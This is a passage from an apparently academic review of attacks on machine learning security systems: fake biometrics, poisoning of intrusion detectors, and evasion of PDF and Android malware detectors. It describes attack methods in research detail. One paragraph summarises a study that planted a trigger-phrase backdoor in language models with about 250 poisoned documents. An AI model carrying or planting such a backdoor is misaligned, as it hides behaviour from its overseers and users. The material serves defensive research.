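A perfect fake has $\alpha = 1$, and a fake that works no better than the impostor's own finger has $\alpha = 0$. Fakes vary in quality, so the simulation draws a new $\alpha$ for each attempt from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Fits to real attacks gave an average $\alpha$ of 0.08 for alginate fingers, 0.23 for gelatin, 0.40 for latex, and 0.91 for photos displayed on a screen. Silicone fingers averaged 0.08 in one collection and 0.40 in another, so the material alone doesn't determine how good a fake is.

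In 2016 Biggio and colleagues tried the model on two collections of fakes that they had not used to build it. At a threshold that rejects 2% of genuine users, the new fake fingerprints got past the likelihood ratio rule 38% of the time, compared with 42% in the model's strongest fingerprint scenario. For faces the figures were 3% and 52%. The researchers point out that results for the actual fakes almost always fell inside the band that the model predicted, but that band runs from useless fakes to nearly perfect ones, so most attacks would fall inside it. The model is more useful for showing how fast a system gets worse as fakes improve than for predicting how well a new fake will work.

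The best of the new fusion rules trained on simulated fakes had the lowest overall false acceptance against the strongest simulated attacks, at 14.0%, compared with 17.1% for multiplying the two scores. Against the new real fakes, the trained rule did worse, at 9.3% compared with 7.1% for multiplication. These results varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence that multiplication is better, but the trained rule's advantage in simulation did not carry over to real fakes.

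### Laboratory tests and their error rates

Many systems now have a separate classifier that tries to tell a live trait from a fake. This is presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection. The international standard for testing it is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Testers make physical fakes, which the standard calls presentation attack instruments, present them and live traits to the sensor, and count the errors. Three of the rates matter most here:

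- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as live.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live traits that it classifies as fake.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that the whole system accepts as the impersonated user.

The IAPAR corresponds to the false acceptance rates under attack in the fusion experiments. It can be much lower than the APCER because a matcher may reject a poor fake that the detector missed.

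The standard defines APCER for one kind of fake at a time, which is the right choice for a security evaluation. If a detector catches every latex finger and misses 60% of gelatin ones, its average error rate on equal numbers of each is 30%, but an attacker who learns of the difference will use gelatin. Materials have no natural order, unlike the number of words changed in an email, so the test gives a list of error rates instead of a security evaluation curve.

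NIST runs the main public test for faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested passive detectors, which don't ask the user to blink or turn their head, on ordinary two-dimensional images. According to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*, NIST used nine types of attack and didn't fully disclose them. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a detector to the test.

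The results depended heavily on the type of fake. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one of the 82 algorithms, from the company ID R&D, had an APCER near zero on printed photos and screen replays. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask test, and describes higher rates as unworkable in practice. Both articles present a vendor's own success, so they are better evidence about the best products than about typical ones. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* notes that combining several detectors also improved performance.

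### Fingerprint detectors in 2025

The LivDet competition has tested detectors of fake fingerprints since 2009. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, the first to give entrants no training data. Entrants had to choose their own data and declare it, which discourages detectors that work only on the organisers' data.

Three teams entered the main part, which used images from two optical scanners. The entry from the company JIIOV had the best balance between rejecting fakes and accepting genuine users. Its detector missed 27.3% of the fakes and rejected 1.3% of the live fingers, and the complete system accepted 16.5% of the fakes. The entry from UNIFESP, a Brazilian university, accepted only 0.22% of the fakes, but it also rejected 99.7% of genuine users.

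The third entry, from the company Dermalog, is hard to judge. Orrù and colleagues report that its detector missed 96.2% of the fakes, but give it an accuracy of 84.9% in another part of the competition. The collection has more than twice as many fakes as live fingers, so the two figures can't both describe the same detector at the same threshold on the same images.

### Materials and devices absent from training

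A detector learns the marks that its training fakes leave in an image, and a new material may leave different ones. LivDet2025 included fakes made with the ScreenSpoof method, in which the attacker photographs the traces a finger has left on a smartphone screen, makes a mould from the photograph, and casts the fake in it. This is closer to what a thief could do than most laboratory fakes, because the user doesn't have to press a finger into anything. Detectors generally missed more of these fakes than of those made with the user's full cooperation. With some materials, such as GLSpro and GSP400n, the APCER was often above 50%. The method and the material changed together in these cases, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. Orrù and colleagues conclude that detecting unknown attacks remains an open problem.

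A change of camera can reduce accuracy as much. The only entry for contactless fingerprints, which are photographed by a phone camera without touch, was right at least 95% of the time on images from two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy. Its training data included images from sensors that were also in the test. Its accuracy fell to 56% on images from a Huawei phone that was new to it. According to the published counts, 828 of the 1,548 Huawei images were fakes, so a detector that labeled every image fake would have scored 53%.

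The stationarity problem again makes the estimate too optimistic. A designer can measure part of the effect by leaving one material at a time out of the training data and testing on it. This shows more realistically how the detector will handle new materials, but only those the laboratory has thought of.

### Images that never pass the sensor

In an injection attack, the attacker needs no physical fake and instead feeds a recorded or generated image into the system after the sensor, for instance through software that imitates a phone's camera. A laboratory test with physical fakes does not cover this. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover attacks at the capture device, and the European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

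How a video reaches the system matters more than whether it is synthetic. Holding up a tablet that plays a generated video of a user's face is a presentation attack, and a replay test covers it at least in part. The camera records the screen along with the face, and the detector can look for glare or the pattern of pixels. Those traces are missing if the attacker injects the same video instead of showing it to the camera, so a near-zero APCER on screen replays is no evidence of safety against injected video.

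LivDet2025 partly tested digital attacks. Its organisers trained a surrogate classifier on fingerprint images from the 2015 competition and used it to work out small changes to images of fakes that detectors had caught. They then submitted the changed images to the entrants' detectors. The attacker in this test knows only that the detector is a neural network. To use such an image against a working scanner, an attacker would have to insert it behind the sensor or make a physical fake that reproduces the changes, and the test does not measure whether either is feasible.

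Injection also makes the perfect-fake assumption more realistic. If an attacker injects a genuine image of the user's finger from the same kind of scanner, the image keeps the detail that a latex cast would lose. The matcher should then give it about the same score as the live finger, as in the NIST simulation. For a system with no protection against injection, the simulated 70% may be a better guide than the 10% that Akhtar measured with silicone.

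## A network intrusion detector trained on tainted traffic

The spammer and the impostor attack classifiers that have finished learning. A network intrusion detector often keeps learning after release because normal traffic changes, so an attacker who can send it traffic can also influence what it learns. Biggio and colleagues simulate a poisoning attack on such a detector in their third example. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, had already studied a simpler detector and proved limits on how far an attacker could shift it.

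### How the detector learns normal traffic

A misuse detector compares traffic with signatures of known attacks, so it misses new ones. An anomaly detector learns a statistical model of normal traffic and raises an alarm at anything that departs from it. It can catch new attacks, but it can also flag harmless traffic that is unusual. Biggio and colleagues note in their chapter on support vector machines that anomaly detectors often have high false-alarm rates.

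The anomaly detector in the experiment reads one network packet at a time. Its features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in the payload, the part of the packet that carries the content. The order of the bytes does not affect these features.

A one-class SVM then learns from normal packets alone. It gives a packet $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2\big) - \rho$$

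where the $x_i$ are the training packets, the $\alpha_i$ are weights that the algorithm learns, and $\rho$ is a threshold. A packet with a negative score is anomalous. The exponential is called a kernel, and measures how similar two packets are. The larger $\gamma$ is, the faster the similarity falls with distance and the narrower the kernel. Another parameter, $\nu$, is an upper limit on the share of training packets that the detector flags. Biggio and colleagues fixed $\nu$ at 0.01 and used the security evaluation to choose $\gamma$.

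Operators regularly retrain such a detector on unlabelled traffic that it has received, which they assume is normal. They can remove any attacks that a misuse detector recognises, and should discard all the collected traffic if a system malfunctions while they are gathering it.

### The simulated attack

To make intrusions look normal to the retrained detector, the attacker can shuffle the payload bytes of a planned intrusion and send the result while the operator is collecting training data. The shuffled packet has the same 256 feature values as the intrusion but does no damage, so the operator has no reason to discard the data. The attacker needs to know only which features the detector uses and that it is a one-class classifier.

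Biggio and colleagues copied the features of the intrusions directly into the training set instead of building shuffled packets. This simplification probably matters little for byte frequencies, although an operator who kept only well-formed web requests might remove many shuffled payloads.

The data were 1,699,822 legitimate packets that a web server received over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious samples from intrusions through HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The training set started with the first 20,000 legitimate packets of day one. The test set held the first 20,000 of day two and all 205 malicious samples. Biggio and colleagues then added copies of the malicious samples to the training set, drawing them at random with replacement, until the copies made up half of its 40,000 packets. They stopped there because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most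 of the training data. As with the spam filters, they measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%.

Without poison, $\gamma = 0.5$ scored slightly better than $\gamma = 0.01$. The score for $\gamma = 0.5$ dropped suddenly as poison was added, and was already the lower of the two when poison made up about 1% of the training set. The score for $\gamma = 0.01$ barely changed until poison exceeded 30%, and then declined only slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend $\gamma = 0.01$, unless the designer thinks an attacker could not inject even 1%.

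### Why a narrow kernel fits each injected point

Two packets whose features are 3 units apart have a similarity of $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.01, when $\gamma = 0.5$, and $e^{-0.09}$, or about 0.91, when $\gamma = 0.01$. With the narrow kernel ($\gamma = 0.5$), a training packet raises the score only near itself, so the score forms a separate peak around each one, including an injected packet far from all legitimate traffic. An intrusion with the same features as the injected packet therefore also scores high. With the wide kernel ($\gamma = 0.01$), every score depends on many training packets, so a few injected packets cannot raise the score around them to the level found among thousands of legitimate ones.

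The size of the attack fits this explanation. A 1% share is about 200 injected packets. Drawing 200 times at random, with replacement, from 205 samples would pick about 130 different ones, so well over half of the test intrusions would have an exact match in the training set.

The result for $\gamma = 0.01$ is weaker than it looks, because the area under the ROC curve does not depend on the detector's own threshold. When 30% of the training set is poison, about 8,600 of its packets are injected. With $\nu = 0.01$, the detector can flag at most 1% of its training set, about 290 packets. At its own threshold it therefore accepts at least 96% of the injected packets, along with any intrusion that has the same features. The wide kernel still ranks intrusions as less normal than most legitimate packets, but the operator needs some known clean traffic to find a threshold that separates them.

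The simulation also tests only one way of choosing the poison. An attacker who designs packets to defeat the wide kernel might do better than one who copies intrusions, so poisoning below the 30% level may still be unsafe.

### A proof for a simpler detector

Kloft and Laskov's detector stores only the average of its training points, called the centroid, and flags any input farther than a fixed radius from it. Only accepted inputs update the centroid, so injecting a copy of an intrusion would not move it. The attacker has to send points just inside the boundary, each moving the centroid slightly towards the intrusion, until the intrusion falls within the radius.

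In the model, the detector starts from clean data, and the attacker can add data but not change or delete any. The attacker also always knows the algorithm and the current centroid. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic because someone who eavesdrops on the same application sees roughly the same traffic as the detector.

Let $D_i$ be the distance, in radii, that the centroid has moved towards the intrusion after $i$ attack points. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best attack point always lies on the line from the centroid to the intrusion, exactly on the boundary. How far it moves the centroid depends on how the detector forgets old data. Under one update rule, called average-out, the new centroid is

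$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

where $n$ is the number of points that the detector's memory represents. The best attack point is one radius from $c$, so each one moves the centroid by $1/n$ of a radius, and $D_i = i/n$. A detector that never forgets gives each new point less influence than the last. The total movement is then at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had analysed this second case in 2006. The table shows the approximate number of attack points needed when $n$ is 1,000.

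| Distance to move the centroid | Average-out rule | Detector that never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | at least 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

The exponential growth gives little protection in practice. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, real exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and the two rules hardly differ over such short distances. A detector that never discards old data also adapts ever more slowly to changes in legitimate traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

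Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to each new one, which should preserve variety in the data. In simulations, the centroid still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster with more features.

### A limit on the attacker's share

So far the attacker supplies all the new traffic. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share $q$ and legitimate users supply the rest. Under the average-out rule, an attack point moves the centroid forward by $1/n$, and a legitimate point on average pulls it back by $D/n$. The centroid stops advancing when the two effects balance:

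$$q \cdot \frac{1}{n} = (1-q)\cdot\frac{D}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. For example, an attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can expect to move the centroid by at most 0.11 radii. An intrusion that starts farther than that outside the boundary should stay outside.

This guarantee rests on further assumptions. Legitimate inputs must come independently from one fixed distribution centred on the original centroid, and all of them must lie within the original radius. The detector must also go on accepting every legitimate input after the centroid has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. They drop this last assumption in a second version of the bound, in which the operator stops the learning and restores a safe state if the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The bound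 then becomes

$$\frac{q + \alpha(1-q)}{(1-q)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $q = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, it rises only from 0.176 to 0.182. To apply it, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new traffic, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

The assumption of a fixed distribution is harder to defend, since operators retrain these detectors because legitimate traffic changes. If legitimate traffic drifts towards an intrusion, the centroid will move with it, and the attacker will need less tainted traffic than the bound suggests.

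Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 classes of exploit, using sequences of three bytes as features. They measured how far each class lay outside the boundary and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to supply, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They also simulated the attack for the exploit that required the highest share. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This agrees well with the prediction, but they simulated only one exploit.

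### What a designer learns from each approach

In the 2012 journal version of their paper, Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments can't establish security guarantees, because security concerns what could happen as well as what happens on average. This is partly right, since the bound covers every attack the model allows, including ones nobody has thought of.

But the bound applies to one simple detector, a centroid, which gives every training point equal weight, so a small amount of poison has a small effect. A one-class SVM with $\nu = 0.01$ can put much of its weight on a few unusual points, which may be the injected ones. A designer therefore can't use Kloft and Laskov's formula to choose between setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 and 0.01, but can compare the two settings directly in the simulation, at least for one attack.

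The two studies also assume different ways of retraining. The simulated SVM learns from everything the attacker injects, while the centroid detector learns only from inputs it accepts. If the SVM's operator discarded packets that the current detector flags, simple copies of intrusions would mostly fail, and the simulation would overstate the damage. The attacker could respond by poisoning the detector gradually, as in Kloft and Laskov's model, but Biggio and colleagues did not test this.

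Real attackers may also be unable to send the attack points used in the proof. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* criticises earlier work, including Kloft and Laskov's, for constructing attack points only in feature space when the kernel is nonlinear, because an attacker has to send real data. This limitation makes the method less useful to an attacker but does not weaken the bound, since restricting the attacker to real data can only reduce the damage. In their web tests, Kloft and Laskov used a linear kernel and approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of real requests. An attacker with full control of the new traffic had to replace at most 35% of the original 250 training points to get an exploit accepted. However, the joined requests can be very long, which might attract attention.

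### A share of the data or a number of samples

Both studies express the attack budget as a share of the training data. For the centroid detector, this is mathematically justified because legitimate traffic keeps pulling the centroid back. An attacker who needs 15% of the traffic has to send far more to a busy site than to a quiet one, and Kloft and Laskov expect the attack to be impractical at highly visible sites. The protection depends on steady legitimate traffic, so an attacker might do better during quiet hours.

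The injected packets' share of the training set is less clearly the right measure for the narrow kernel. If each injected packet creates its own peak, the number of different intrusions the attacker copies may matter more than the amount of legitimate traffic around them. The 2014 experiment can't show which matters more, because it always used 20,000 legitimate packets, so share and number rose together. The choice of measure affects how a designer reads the result, because the server received about 340,000 packets a day, and 200 injected packets would be 1% of the experiment's training set but only 0.06% of a day's traffic.

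Language models are very different from intrusion detectors, but recent work on them found that a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish only when the input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

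Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. An evaluation that tested only such percentages would miss an attack that needs 250 documents, and a designer who thought no attacker could supply 155,000 would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, so the number of poisoned examples was not the only factor.

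These results do not carry over directly to intrusion detectors. A backdoor links a behaviour to a phrase that ordinary text probably almost never contains, so clean documents do little to weaken that link. In the centroid detector, by contrast, every legitimate packet reduces the attack's effect. The narrow-kernel SVM may be closer to the backdoor case, because distant legitimate packets hardly affect the peak around an injected one, but nobody tested this in the studies described here. A designer could test it by injecting the same 200 packets into training sets of 20,000 and 340,000 legitimate packets and comparing the results.

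## PDF malware detectors and what the attacker knows

Unlike the linear spam filters, most malware detectors have no simple rule for finding the best attack, so a security estimate depends on how well the evaluator searches for attacks as well as on what the attacker knows. PDF malware detectors are useful for separating these two effects, because several groups attacked the same few detectors between 2013 and 2019 under different assumptions.

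A PDF file is a hierarchy of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, with keywords that identify each object's type. A malicious PDF contains an object, often a script, that exploits a flaw in the program that opens the file. The detectors in these studies classify a file by its structure and contents, such as how many pages and fonts it has, without opening it.

### A gradient attack on keyword counts

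In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested detectors whose features count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. They took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate files from the web, and split them at random into halves for training and testing. They did this five times and averaged the results. The simulated attacker can add keywords but not remove any, because removing an object is likely to break the file. The attack budget $d_{\max}$ is the number of keywords the attacker may add, up to 50.

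Write $x^0$ for the feature list of the original malicious file and $g(x)$ for the detector's score, which is higher the more malicious a file looks. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x} g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge x^0, \quad \sum_i (x_i - x_i^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The attacker wants the lowest possible score, not one just below the threshold, because the designer could catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to find a low score. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of $g$, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, and makes the allowed change closest to the direction of steepest decrease. It repeats this until the score stops falling or the file reaches the limit on changes.

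For a linear SVM, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. The attack therefore keeps adding the most useful keyword until its count reaches the detector's cap of 100, whereas the spammer could use each word only once. With 5 to 10 added keywords, almost every malicious file got past the linear SVM at a threshold that flags 0.5% of legitimate files. SVMs with the same type of kernel as the intrusion detector were somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust.

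The neural networks appeared hard to evade largely because the search worked poorly against them. Their output is $g = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$. This factor is 0.25 for a file that scores 0.5, but only about 0.0001 for one that scores 0.9999. The score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the descent stopped after a few steps.

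Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the attack towards regions with many legitimate files:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,x_i)}{h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is a width parameter, not the weighted sum from before. The $x_i$ are the $n$ legitimate files nearest to $x$, and $d$ is the total difference in keyword counts. With the paper's settings ($\lambda = 500$, $h = 10$, $n = 50$), a legitimate file 10 keywords away lowers $F$ by about 3.7 and one 50 keywords away by about 0.07. The attack can therefore find a direction even where $g$ is flat. With this term, many more files evaded the neural networks. Fewer evaded the linear SVM, because the pull towards legitimate files leads the attack away from the most direct route and uses up the budget.

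A designer who used only plain gradient descent would probably have chosen a neural network for the wrong reason. Researchers later made the same mistake with many defences for image classifiers. The designer should run both versions of the attack and count a file as missed if either succeeds.

The results so far assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the trained detector. This attacker collects 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the detector, and labels them using the detector's output. The attacker then trains a surrogate classifier on the labeled files and runs the gradient attack on it. Without the added term, the resulting feature lists evaded the real detector almost as often as those of the attacker with perfect knowledge.

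That result favours the attacker in two ways. The 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, which a real attacker might not have. The attack also changed only feature lists, on the assumption that matching PDF files would be easy to make.

### PDFrate under partial knowledge

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested both assumptions by attacking PDFrate, a detector then running as an online service that scored any uploaded PDF for maliciousness. PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". It used 202 features, of which its designers had documented 135. Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 of them, but could only increase the values of 33 of those 68.

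The attack started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's training set. PDFrate gave 97 of them a maliciousness score of 100%. Each file received dummy content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counts. Wepawet, a malware analysis service, was then used to confirm that the altered files were still malicious.

The files matched the intended feature lists only roughly, because many features depend on one another. For one file, the intended list included 918 end-of-object markers and a size of minus 426,760 bytes. The resulting file had 465 markers and a size of 26,782 bytes.

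The attacker knows the documented features in all four scenarios, and may also know the training data, the algorithm or both. An attacker who lacks the training data uses about 10,000 other PDFs instead, and one who doesn't know the algorithm trains an SVM as the surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks. The mimicry attack copies the features of a legitimate file as far as possible. It does this with 30 legitimate files and submits only the version that does best against the surrogate. The second attack is the 2013 gradient attack with its added term. It works on an SVM but not on a random forest, because a random forest's score has no usable gradient. The table gives the median PDFrate score after each attack.

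| What the attacker knows | Mimicry | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% | not applicable |
| Features and training data | between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| Features, training data and algorithm | 28% | not applicable |

At a 50% threshold, at least three quarters of the files would have got through in every case except mimicry by the least informed attacker. For mimicry, knowing the algorithm lowered the median by 5 points, and also knowing the training data lowered it by another 9. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features matters most. This is plausible, since knowing only the features allowed an attacker to lower the median from 100% to 34%, but Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who lacked that knowledge.

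The surrogate was useful even though it was inaccurate. The SVM trained on the substitute collection classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, and it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as legitimate before they were altered. Attacking it still produced files that lowered PDFrate's median score to 34%.

A poor surrogate is much less reliable for predicting how well an attack will work. A local random forest trained on the substitute data gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When Šrndić and Laskov trained the local copy on PDFrate's own data, the two medians were 29% and 28%. An evaluator can therefore use a surrogate to create attacks, but should measure how well they work on the real detector.

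The scores also reflect a weakness in how PDFrate reads files, which it did not learn from data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, distinguish attacks on the learned rule from attacks on untrained parts of a system, such as those that exploit errors in reading the input. PDFrate scanned the raw bytes of a file without working out which parts a PDF reader would use. Šrndić and Laskov admit that someone who knows what to look for could easily detect their additions. They believed that an attacker could hide the changes better, but did not build such files. A stricter file reader might have stopped this attack without any change to the random forest.

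### Searching over whole files

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) uses an attack that does not rely on such a reading error or on a surrogate. The attacker knows roughly what kind of features the detector uses, and can submit files to it and see their scores. The attack randomly deletes objects from a malicious file, or inserts or substitutes objects from legitimate files. It keeps the most promising variants and changes them again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants each.

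Random changes often break malware, so each variant also runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine where a file can run without doing harm. The sandbox opens the variant in a PDF reader and records the internet addresses it tries to contact. A variant counts as a success only if it behaves like the original and the detector classifies it as legitimate.

Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious files from Contagio and ended with 500 seed files. They excluded most of the others because those files showed no network activity in the sandbox. Both target detectors also had to recognise each seed as malicious before any change.

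One target was a local reimplementation of PDFrate with the 135 documented features. The other was Hidost, an SVM that records which of 6,087 structural paths occur in a file. A structural path is the chain of references from the top of the file's hierarchy to an object. The search reportedly succeeded for all 500 seeds against both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took just under six days for PDFrate and about two days for Hidost.

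The successful variants showed that PDFrate had learned to treat the absence of fonts as a sign of malware, because malware authors had seldom put text in their files. For one seed, inserting pages from a legitimate document lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43. A single change of this kind was enough for 155 of the 500 seeds to evade detection.

### Why Hidost resisted an earlier attack

Hidost's designers, the same two researchers who attacked PDFrate, had already tested Hidost against what they called the strongest conceivable mimicry attack. The number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Their test let the attacker add content but not remove it. Xu and colleagues also allowed deletions, which were used in 2,098 of their 2,859 successful variants against Hidost. An attacker could remove some objects that are common in malware without disabling the file.

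The other 761 variants only added content, which suggests that the earlier test had also missed attacks within its own limits. A mimicry attack makes a file resemble legitimate files in general, whereas the search by Xu and colleagues kept whatever changes lowered Hidost's score for the specific file. The earlier estimate was too optimistic because the test restricted the attacker too much and used a weaker search.

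Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds, but variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Changing a file's structural paths tends to change PDFrate's counts too, while adding pages and fonts has little effect on which paths occur. An attacker's success with a surrogate can therefore depend heavily on the surrogate's features.

The search can require 960 scores for a single seed, from 48 variants in each of 20 generations. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, notes that this may be impractical for an attacker with limited time, computing power or queries. In 2016, Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make their search infeasible, though they doubted that it would protect weak features for long. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described a search that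 uses only the detector's decision to accept or reject a file. This search also evaded PDFrate and Hidost for all of the same 500 seeds, so hiding the scores is not enough to prevent evasion.

### Training on feature lists and testing on files

PDFrate's designers had proposed defending it by retraining on simulated attacks. They expected an attacker to give the most informative features random values typical of legitimate files, so they altered some malicious training samples in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov found that this protected a local copy of PDFrate against the expected attack, but the retrained copy's accuracy against their own mimicry attack stayed below 10%. They also found that the expected attack worked mainly in feature space and hardly worked when they built real files, because changing some features disturbed others.

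Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2019, examined this problem more systematically. They retrained detectors in rounds. In each round they attacked the current detector, added the successful disguises to the training data as malicious samples, and trained again. One set of detectors learned from the whole-file search of Xu and colleagues. Another learned from a simpler attacker who changes feature values directly and minimises

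$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's score, $x_M$ is the original malicious feature list, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of changing it. Tong and colleagues then ran the whole-file search on 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows the share of these files for which the search failed.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on feature lists | Retrained on real files |
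|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFrate features, as numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate features, as present or absent | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The 16% figure is a correction to an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported that every seed evaded the 2013 version of Hidost, but Tong and colleagues found an error in how the search program extracted Hidost's features. Even after the correction, 84 of the 100 files evaded it, so the main finding stands. The error makes the more detailed counts for Hidost less certain, including the share of variants that only added content. It might also explain why Hidost recognised just 502 of the 1,384 files that were otherwise suitable as seeds.

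How well feature lists substitute for real files depends on the detector. For both versions of Hidost, about a third of the test files could evade detection after training on feature lists, but almost none could after training on real files. For the numerical PDFrate features, the two methods did about equally well, differing by 4 files in 100, which could be chance. Training on feature lists also made the detectors worse at catching ordinary malware at very low false positive rates, where malware detectors usually have to operate.

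The version that recorded only whether each PDFrate feature was present resisted the search without retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues. That detector may be hard to evade, or its scores may have given the search too little guidance. Hidost's record is a reason to be cautious about a detector that has withstood one kind of search.

The simple attacker can change any feature, including those that a malicious file needs to work. Tong and colleagues therefore identified "conserved features", which an attacker cannot change in isolation without disabling the malware. An example is the path to the object that holds a malicious script. Once they kept these features fixed during the simulated attacks, training on feature lists also became effective for structure-based detectors. Later work on Android malware developed more formal constraints of this kind.

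Training on real files also had a drawback, because detectors that had learned from the whole-file search were fragile against other attacks that Tong and colleagues tried. Detectors trained on feature lists with conserved features remained highly robust to all of these attacks. The 96% and 98% in the table are therefore good estimates for one search program but poor ones for an attacker who uses another method.

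### Later detectors

As tests of particular detectors, these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The 500 seeds exploited flaws reported in 2007 and 2009, and the sandbox ran an equally old version of Acrobat Reader. But the underlying weakness persisted in research detectors. In *PDF-Malware* (2021), an attacker with full knowledge evaded a neural network trained on Contagio more than 98% of the time by only adding objects to malicious files, much as in 2013.

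Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, tried to rule out simple attacks by training a detector to provably satisfy stated properties. One such property is that a malicious file must remain classified as malicious however many pages from legitimate documents someone inserts, which would cover the page insertions that had worked so well against PDFrate. Against white-box attackers not bound by the properties, the detector's robust accuracy was 7% higher than that of any detector they compared it with. Adaptive attackers who searched over whole files needed up to 21 times as many changes to evade it. The proofs apply only to the stated properties, so evidence of robustness to other changes still depends on how thoroughly the designer searches for attacks.

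## Android malware detectors, from altered features to working apps

The PDF studies showed how much an estimate can change when the attacker has to produce real files. Research on Android malware also shows the effect of time, because apps and attacks both change after release. Drebin, a detector published in 2014, has a long record of attacks. Researchers first changed its feature lists, then built working apps, and most recently attacked it month by month while a simulated operator retrained it.

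### Drebin and a variant with bounded weights

Drebin examines an Android app without running it. It reads the manifest file, which lists the app's components and requested permissions, and searches the compiled code for network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each item it finds is a text string that serves as a binary feature, like a word in a spam filter. The classifier is a linear SVM that flags apps that score 0 or more.

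Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested Drebin on 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. These contained more than a million features, of which they kept the 10,000 that best separated the two classes. They also built a variant called Sec-SVM, which solves the usual SVM training problem with limits on the weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w^{\mathrm{ub}}$$

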